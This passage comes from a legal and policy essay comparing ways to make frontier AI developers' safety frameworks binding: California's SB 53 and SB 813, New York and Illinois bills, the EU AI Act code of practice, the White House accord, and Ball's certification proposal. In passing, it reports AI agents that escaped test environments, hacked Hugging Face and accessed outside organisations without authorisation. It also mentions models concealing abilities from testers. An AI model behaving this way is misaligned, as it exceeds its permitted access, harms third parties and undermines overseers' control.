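This definition prevents a developer from leaving out risks such as biological weapons from its framework. It probably also limits which promises become binding. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a promise about unlawful discrimination in the same document may have no force under that law.

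The central duty, in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The developer must describe how it approaches ten topics, but it still makes most of the important decisions itself.

| Topic the framework must address | What the developer still decides |
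|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to adopt, and how fully |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where they lie, and whether to use several tiers |
| Safeguards based on test results | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Assessment by third parties | Whom to use, and what access to give them |
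| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update |
| Security of unreleased model weights | The level of protection |
| Critical safety incidents | How to identify them and respond |
| Internal governance | Who decides, and who checks |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | What limits apply inside the company |

Under SB 53, a developer whose framework omits a required topic risks a penalty. However, the law sets no limit on the risk a developer may accept. A company must explain how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but it may conclude that a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe is tolerable. It could also set its threshold for biological risk so high that no current model would reach it.

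The Act also requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus practices, but it does not list any or require the developer to adopt one. If the developer commits to a particular standard in its framework, however, it must follow that standard because it has a legal duty to comply with the framework. A NIST standard could therefore be compulsory for one developer but optional for its competitor.

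A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it without anyone's permission. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Act does not expressly require publication before the change takes effect, so the developer could arguably work for up to a month under rules the public has not seen. It can weaken a threshold shortly before testing a model that would have crossed it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, the agency could have refused such a change.

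No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement, whether in its framework or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company could therefore be in breach if its chief executive falsely told a journalist that it had completed a promised test. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

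Other provisions help outsiders compare a framework with what the company does. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise the assessments its framework required, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report a violation to the attorney general without retaliation. Braithwaite went further by requiring the compliance director to report violations. The Act lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, so the public may not see every rule that binds a company.

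### How a private sentence becomes a legal duty

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" biological threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. When OpenAI made that commitment, no frontier AI statute required the company to keep it. California's SB 53 now requires OpenAI to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework for this purpose, rather than writing a separate document, it would have a legal duty to keep each of the document's commitments on catastrophic risk, including this one, even though SB 53 does not mention the "High" threshold.

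If OpenAI then deployed such a model without the safeguards, it would be liable under section 22757.15, which penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general, not a person harmed by the model, can sue for this penalty. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue of any company the duty covers.

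How much a legally binding framework requires of a developer depends on how the developer words it. To enforce OpenAI's framework, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company's safeguards did not "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A framework that required a named test and a minimum score would be much easier to enforce. A company that wrote only that it "may consider" pausing development could continue without violating its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that such wording was common when the frameworks were voluntary, and the prospect of a penalty gives lawyers another reason to prefer it.

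California adopted both kinds of enforcement that Ayres and Braithwaite described but omitted the approval step meant to make the rules worth enforcing. Braithwaite thought company rules could be specific because each set would cover only one company's circumstances, and his proposal gave an agency the power to send back rules that were too lenient. SB 53 lets a developer write rules for its own circumstances, but no agency reviews them, so the developer can write rules as vague as "true and fair" in the accounting example and easily comply with them. SB 53 also lacks the threat of harsher state rules for a company that proposes weak ones.

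### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own protocol allowed it. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended Act measures a developer's conduct mainly against the developer's own framework.

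Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028. In California, the attorney general may never learn that a developer skipped a promised test unless an employee reports it or the company's published summaries show it. An auditor would look for such failures. The audit may also discourage vague promises, since an auditor cannot easily confirm that a company did what was "appropriate".

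Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms that choose and pay their own private auditors may get lenient inspections, and the regulator then has to watch both the firm and the auditor. If the audit standard is the developer's own framework, even a strict auditor can find only that the company skipped a test, not that the test was too easy.

### What California dropped after the SB 1047 veto

SB 1047 would have held developers to standards beyond their own promises. Besides its shutdown rule, it would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of it, and made them hire outside auditors every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI after the veto. SB 53 followed the group's emphasis on transparency, and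 legislators then weakened the bill. The California Assembly's *SB 53* analysis describes an earlier version that required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The enacted law has no such audits. Another analysis, by the California Legislature, records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure. SB 53 refers to due care only in its findings, which carry no penalty and state that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

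### Consistency and adequacy

Critics such as ARI object that these laws hold developers to their own commitments without ensuring that their safeguards are adequate. They are right about SB 53, which may even treat the more careful company worse. A developer that completes nine of the ten demanding tests it promised has broken the law, while a competitor that promised only two easy tests and completed both has complied.

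Regulators can check whether a company follows its plan without being able to judge the plan's quality, as American meat inspection shows. The US Department of Agriculture required each meat and poultry plant it oversaw to write a plan for controlling contamination, and its inspectors were present continuously. Coglianese and Lazer report that these inspectors could judge whether a plant carried out its plan but not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. Yet a plant could still break the rules by writing an inadequate plan or shipping contaminated food. The department also set separate limits for E. coli and Salmonella, whereas SB 53 has no comparable test of results.

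Supporters can answer that a legislature should not fix an acceptable level of risk before anyone knows how to measure it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that they see the law as a first step towards transparency. Publishing the frameworks lets researchers, customers and legislators find the weakest ones. SB 53 still allows a company to lower its safeguards, but the company has to explain the change in public, so it can't quietly abandon them under commercial pressure as it could with a voluntary promise.

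This reply is more convincing about broken promises than about weak ones. The legislature's findings call for standardised and objective reporting, but SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds. A reader told that two models are both below "high" risk may learn little, because the companies can define "high" differently. Publicity also works only if someone with influence over the company can recognise a weak framework and cares enough to act.

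Supporters have a better answer in SB 53's provision that its duties are cumulative with those under other laws, so a developer cannot escape those other duties by complying with its own framework. A person harmed by a model could still sue for negligence and argue that a reasonable developer would have tested more or set a lower threshold. A court could then judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which the attorney general could not do when enforcing the framework duty. The court would normally do so only after the harm, and the claimant would have to prove that the developer's conduct caused it.

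An approval step would let the state judge a framework before the developer releases a model. The agency could let thresholds differ between developers, but it could also return a framework that left a serious risk untested, or ask why one company's biological threshold was much higher than its competitors'. California would have to hire people able to judge those explanations, and the legislature would have to set a minimum standard for them to use when refusing a framework.

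## The case for a code written jointly under statute

The European Union has the legal minimum that California lacks, although the AI Act states it in very general terms. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever they have promised in their own documents. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted with industry and other groups, describes how they can do this. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework to its specification. This is still integration in Allott's terms, but the code adds a layer of public rules, absent from the American state laws, between the statute and the company's document.

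### The duties in the Act

The Act calls a developer that puts a model on the EU market a "provider". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that its development, release or use may create;
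- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

A systemic risk is one that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. Such risks include harm to public health, security and fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities this advanced if its training used more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission. That is a tenth of the American threshold. METR notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above the EU threshold or include one below it. CSIS concluded that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

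Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough or what makes protection "adequate". Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply that detail. The Commission published the current code in July 2025. It and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was adequate. Only the code's Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55.

### What a signatory has to write

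The chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains ten commitments, the first of which is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. A signatory first identifies the risks its model poses. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, using sources such as past incidents and information about similar models.

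For each of the four, the signatory defines tiers according to what a model can do, much as OpenAI does with its "High" and "Critical" thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The framework then has to explain:

- which safeguards the company would need at each tier, in outline;
- how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound;
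- when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- at what points in a model's life it will run extra, lighter tests;
- who in the company is responsible for each part of the process, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed.

The provider sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must include a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can bypass safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. It may have to withhold, recall or restrict access to the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

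A signatory must reassess its framework within 12 months of releasing a model and every year after that, or earlier if something undermines the framework, such as a serious incident. The company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and list any failures and the reasons for them. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why. SB 53 does not require a developer to review its own lapses in this way.

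### What the AI Office receives

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| The framework and any update, unredacted | Within five business days of the company's approval |
| A report on each new model | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| An updated report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
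| A first report on a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |
| A final report on the incident | Within 60 days of its resolution |

In its report on a new model, which the code calls a Model Report, a company must justify its decision to proceed and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It must also describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

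These reports let the AI Office compare developers even if they define "high" risk differently, because they include each company's definition, test, score and samples. The public sees less than in California, since a signatory has to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Oversight in Europe therefore depends more on capable officials and less on attentive outsiders than it does in California.

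### What the provider still decides

The provider chooses its tiers, the safeguards for each and the size of its safety margin. It can estimate a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of as a probability. It could also satisfy the rule about an unreached tier by placing that tier beyond any foreseeable model. This is harder to hide because the provider must justify its tiers to the AI Office and forecast when it will reach the next one, and a forecast of several decades would raise questions.

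The code sets defaults on some subjects and lets signatories depart from them. For example, it lists security measures, but a signatory may use alternatives that achieve the same objectives if it explains them in its Model Report. Signatories also choose their outside evaluators. METR explains that a signatory should engage them for each new frontier model and at least every six months for its most capable ones, unless the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed.

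Much of the code depends on the word "appropriate", which also weakened many voluntary frameworks. The code defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for controlling systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, matches the state of the art or goes further. A provider would therefore struggle to defend a weak safeguard as appropriate when its competitors use a better one. The definition is less useful if the whole industry neglects a risk, because "best practice" means what providers themselves accept as best.

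### What signing changes

The code itself imposes no obligations, according to the Commission. A provider that signs and follows it can cite this to show that it meets its duties under Article 55, but under the code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The main benefits of signing are practical. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and said that it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

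A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests that the provider do a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since officials will know less about how they work.

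A provider that followed a harmonised standard would enjoy a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covered, and the Commission would have to show that the provider had nevertheless broken them. A signatory of the code has evidence of compliance but no such presumption, so the Commission could accept that a company followed every measure in the code and still ask it to prove that it had met Article 55. The difference may matter little while the Commission mostly checks adherence to the code, but the Commission announced that policy in guidelines that are not binding.

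Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. The guidelines describe the code as a temporary tool and the standard as still to be developed, and it is unclear whether European standards bodies have started work on one for these models. If the Commission requests a standard and the result is late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself.

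A developer that fails to follow its own framework also faces different consequences under the code than under SB 53. A signatory that does so has departed from the code and weakened its evidence of compliance, but has not broken the law for that reason alone. The code creates no obligations, so the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act before fining the signatory.

### Who signed

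By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, are not on the list.

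The number of signatories overstates the number of safety frameworks the code covers, because companies whose models pose no systemic risk can also sign. The code may still lead developers such as Mistral to write frameworks. By December 2025, Mistral had not published the one it promised at Seoul. If it provides a model with systemic risk, its signature commits it to write a framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

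The Commission gives companies a commercial reason to sign by promising signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign gives up those advantages but is freer to argue that Article 55 requires less than the code describes. A company can also accept only part of the code, as xAI did by signing the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

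During the code's first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that ceiling is far above California's $1 million per violation. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

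The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

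Other accounts differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It adds that the requests do not imply that the Commission has found a violation.

At least some of the requests concerned failures to control AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, describes two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is an early sign that the Commission will ask for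 more than signatories choose to publish.

The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise. Officials will still need access to the models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the problem could happen again.

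Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at that stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, say this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules to testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

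The code explicitly covers development. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the code cannot extend the Act. If a court decided that Article 55 does not apply to models in testing, a signatory could ignore these commitments during testing without breaking the law. The Commission could respond that Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from "the development" of a model. This argument is strongest when the model, or an earlier version of it, is already on the market.

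### A public minimum with private detail

Supporters can argue that this design holds developers to more than their own promises without requiring officials to fix thresholds too early. The developer chooses its thresholds, but the law requires it to defend that choice to a regulator.

SB 53 penalises a developer that promises ten demanding tests and completes nine, while a competitor that promises two easy tests and runs both complies. A code written jointly under statute would change that outcome. In Europe, the more careful company could argue that its nine tests satisfied Article 55, while the other would have to explain how two easy tests amounted to a state-of-the-art evaluation. This result is more sensible, and it gives companies less reason to keep their promises few and vague.

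However, the AI Office does not approve frameworks or models in advance, whereas the agency in Braithwaite's proposal would have approved company rules in advance. The Office receives the framework after the company has adopted it, and the full Model Report may arrive up to three weeks after the model's release, so people could be using a dangerous model before any official has read the case for its safety. The Commission can order a recall, but a recall would achieve little if others had already downloaded the model's published weights.

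How strict the minimum is also depends on the Commission's judgement. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so the AI Office must decide case by case whether a company's justification is good enough. The office has around 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few. If it is lenient, the European system could become similar to California's, but with less information for the public.

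Detailed guidance on a legal minimum can lower that minimum in practice. According to IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, Benifei and four other members of the European Parliament complained that late changes to the code had removed elements of public transparency and weakened its provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They argued that the code narrowed the Act. In principle, a weak code cannot narrow the Act, because Article 55 still applies in full. But if the Commission looks mainly at whether signatories follow the code, it may not check anything the code omits.

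### Whether the code will harden or fall behind

Critics of this design can point to ways a voluntary code could become a uniform rule. The Commission can approve it through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission already recommends that non-signatories measure themselves against it. Signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations around the world.

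Even if hardening of this kind required every provider to follow the code, each would still write its own framework and choose its own tiers, so it would not be unification in Allott's sense. The frameworks might come to look alike, and METR (2025) has drawn up a sample framework that marks which parts derive from the code. Shared headings make frameworks easier to compare but leave companies free to set different thresholds. A harmonised standard could go further by prescribing the tiers and safeguards themselves. A provider would then have a strong incentive to copy them to gain the presumption of conformity, and its own framework would add little.

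The opposite danger is that the code changes too slowly. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, so the first review could come as late as mid-2027. Developers can revise their own frameworks much faster. The drafters tried to allow for this by often referring to the "state of the art" instead of naming particular tests, so a signatory's duties should rise as methods improve. They also exempted a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights are already public, so that commitment relaxes as the weights of more capable models become public.

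References to the state of the art keep the code current only where some developer has already found a better method. If no company yet knew how to reliably contain the agents that escaped from testing in the summer of 2026, a signatory could not have learned how from those references. In such a case, the AI Office can still rely on the general duty to mitigate systemic risk, and a provider can no longer defend itself by saying it did everything the code described.

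## The case for leaving frameworks voluntary

Supporters of coexistence can argue that developers will promise more if their frameworks stay voluntary. Suppose a developer wants to promise that before each release it will check whether its model is concealing abilities from testers. The methods for this are unreliable, so the developer may fail. In a voluntary framework, it can still make the promise, publish what went wrong and try another method the next year. If breaking the promise carries a penalty, the developer's lawyers will probably remove the promise from the framework.

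Supporters of voluntary frameworks can also argue that developers are still discovering which practices work. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that many legal thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a second phase of training. Lawmakers had designed the thresholds before developers adopted that method. Ball expects people to solve AI safety problems piecemeal and never perfectly.

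The evidence that developers make bolder promises when frameworks are voluntary is mixed. Some voluntary frameworks included conditions for halting development, but vague wording was also common, so developers do not always make firm promises even when there is no penalty for breaking them. The argument also assumes that developers generally keep promises nobody enforces, which ARI disputes.

Even under a voluntary framework, a company that lies about its safeguards or carelessly injures someone can face legal action under existing law. If that threat were severe enough, it would discourage ambitious promises just as a statutory penalty does. Voluntary frameworks and existing law work best together if the law punishes dishonesty and carelessness but tolerates an honest failure to meet an ambitious target.

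### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies made new voluntary promises at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives the full title of their accord as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so it is the same one-page text as the "Joint Commitment" that some commentators discuss. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although both companies have signed the EU code.

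According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
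- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive the internal and external reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. None of the four commitments contains a capability threshold or a condition for stopping development. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. The auditor's task is also narrow, since controls can operate as a developer intended and still be too weak. Critics find the same gap between consistency and adequacy in California's law.

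The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Supporters of coexistence can still take some encouragement from the companies' commitment. California's legislators removed an annual outside audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and a year later six companies volunteered for outside assessment. But they signed after AI agents had hacked outside organisations and while Congress was considering binding rules. The prospect of regulation probably helped persuade them, and their commitment may weaken if that prospect recedes.

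The Cato Institute welcomes the accord as a flexible form of self-regulation. However, it worries that a new developer could ignore the accord and that smaller companies had no say in standards that may eventually govern them.

The government's scheme for voluntary testing before release, which follows from the June executive order, has a similar weakness. A voluntary standard usually spreads when other companies copy it, and they cannot copy rules they have not seen. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the scheme sets requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and protects companies' intellectual property. Officials reviewed it with the largest developers in August. Smaller labs were unhappy that Washington kept the rules private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

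### Deception claims

Cato thinks publicity gives the accord some force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that do not live up to their public promises. Federal law forbids deceptive commercial practices. To establish deception, the FTC has to show that:

- the company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead customers;
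- customers acting reasonably in the circumstances would have understood it that way;
- the claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a choice such as whether to buy the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered harm. If a signatory of the accord told customers that an outside evaluator had assessed its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a straightforward case. A claim that the controls are "robust" would be much harder to prove false, and Cato asks which agency or document would define the word. The FTC could also have difficulty proving materiality. A bank choosing an AI supplier may care about its safety audits, but a student paying for a chatbot may never have heard of the developer's biological weapons threshold.

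Deception law fits the argument for ambitious promises fairly well, because a developer that announces a difficult goal, misses it and admits this has not misled anyone. But a developer can also avoid liability by openly weakening its framework before it acts, much as it can under SB 53.

A first FTC case normally ends with an order to stop the deception, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order. Cato also complains that the accord sets no limits on the government's response. Officials might sue, or they might use export controls to block a company's models, as they did with Anthropic's.

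### Negligence

A person harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often look to industry practice to decide what was reasonable, so a standard can affect whether a developer is liable even if no statute requires developers to follow it.

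*Incentives or Obligations*, Fryc's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, cites two court decisions. A South Carolina court said that evidence of industry standards is often "highly probative" of the standard of care. A federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible but not conclusive. Some claimants may instead argue that an AI model is a defective product, which does not require them to prove carelessness. Most states let courts consider industry standards in those cases too.

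A developer can use such evidence to show that it followed the same practices as its competitors, but a claimant can use the developer's own framework to show that the company knew about a danger and thought a safeguard was feasible. When deciding on punitive damages, courts have refused to treat compliance with industry standards as good faith where a manufacturer resisted a safer design to save money, or knew of a remaining risk and did not warn people.

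Under negligence law, a developer that could not make a difficult new test work may still have acted reasonably if it used the best available alternative. The law is less predictable than this suggests, because neither of Fryc's two examples concerned AI. Fryc concludes that voluntary standards are becoming "de facto legal requirements", which seems too strong, because the standards are evidence that a court may weigh and reject. Cato argues more cautiously that the accord could become an industry custom that courts apply even to companies that never signed it, but this would take years of litigation.

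### Laws that reward following a standard

A legislature can make the reward more certain by writing it into statute. Texas gives companies an affirmative defence if they comply with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. Because it is an affirmative defence, the company would have to prove that it had complied.

Colorado's original AI Act required companies that use AI systems to adopt a risk management programme in line with a recognised framework, and gave those that complied a defence in actions brought by the attorney general. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards.

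Fryc also describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to prove that it had tested and audited its system according to industry best practice. It would also have to file a data sheet with the attorney general describing the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results.

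These laws reward companies for following an outside standard, and a developer's own safety framework counts only if it meets that standard. NIST's guide covers risk management in general and sets no capability thresholds, so a frontier developer could qualify for a defence without promising to withhold a dangerous model.

### Ball's bargain

Ball's proposal offers a larger reward and attaches it to standards written for frontier AI. It would work as follows:

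1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security, and developers may choose a body or stay out of the system.
3. The body certifies a developer that meets its standards and audits the developer every year.
4. The certified developer gains a safe harbour from tort claims, which are private lawsuits for injury or loss, when the harm results from someone else's misuse of its models.
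5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission periodically audits and relicenses each body, and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently.

If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal, but not the developer for failing to block the requests, unless its conduct fell under one of the exceptions. If the developer's own model escaped from an internal system and committed the fraud, the victims could still sue the developer. The safe harbour would probably not have covered the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026, since the agents were OpenAI's own. The safe harbour also would not affect claims under other statutes, such as consumer protection law, so the FTC could still act.

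Ball argues that misuse suits are a poor way to govern AI because it is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network, and fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. Negligence law also depends on which harms a company could reasonably foresee, and people can misuse intelligence in almost unlimited ways. Without some other system, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real standards based on whatever cases came before them.

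The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company carries a fraudster's words, whereas a model may write them. Ball himself says that only developers can take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests, which is a reason to hold them liable when they neglect that monitoring.

A developer will join if certification and any extra safeguards cost less than the lawsuits it expects to avoid. Ball thinks tort law probably applies to developers for at least some harms, but courts have not settled how far. If courts rarely hold developers liable for misuse, the safe harbour is worth little and few companies will join. Companies will join readily if courts often do, but victims then give up valuable claims. Ball observes that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine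 compensation programme. His proposal does not include a compensation fund to replace the claims it removes.

Ball also offers weaker versions. The safe harbour could cover only harms below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, or the developer could lose its protection altogether. He would also accept replacing the full safe harbour with such a presumption for every tort claim, though he expects some companies would then decline to join.

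The proposal lies between coexistence and integration in Allott's scheme. No developer has to join, and each can keep a stricter framework of its own. But a certified developer's legal protection depends on the private body's standards, which gives those standards some legal force.

### What California enacted

California came close to adopting a version of this bargain in SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Legislators removed most of the reward before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the successive versions.

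| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | A government commission | Protection from tort claims over misuse, with exceptions |
| Early version of SB 813 | The attorney general, for renewable three-year terms | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in suits over injury or property damage |
| SB 813 as signed | The Government Operations Agency | A court may take the audit into account |

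The signed law approves auditors ("independent verification organisations") but creates no safety certificate for developers. Under section 8898.4, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Under the same section, the law does not require any developer to have an audit and is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

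Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls that phrase unclear. The benefit is small in any case, because the Florida court treated advisory guidelines almost the same way without a statute. A claimant could presumably also rely on an audit that found serious faults.

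AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law must first join a state registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and the state can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. The rule may not cover an evaluator who checks only a company's promises under the White House accord, unless the same controls are part of the company's SB 53 framework.

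### Whether certifiers would compete on leniency

A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose an undemanding one. Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a certifier's licence if one client's poorly supervised model causes a major harm. Every other client would then lose its protection too, so careful developers would want to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

The threat of revoking a certifier's licence works only if developers believe the commission would carry it out. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they might all use one or two certifiers. Revoking a licence could then expose much of the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commissioners might hesitate. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was only moderately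 lenient might keep its licence.

The commission could catch moderate leniency earlier if it judged the standards themselves when it issued or renewed a licence. But Ball would limit its review of applications mainly to technical competence, and would not give it broad power to make rules. He fears a stronger commission would attract political interference. He may be right, but his design leaves nobody with a clear duty to say that a certifier's standard is too low.

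California's SB 813 addresses a simpler cause of leniency, how the auditor is paid. An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but may not accept payment that depends on the result. It still has a reason to be lenient, because a satisfied client may hire it again. The accord requires an "independent" auditor, but its four commitments include no rules on payment.

### Harm before any sanction

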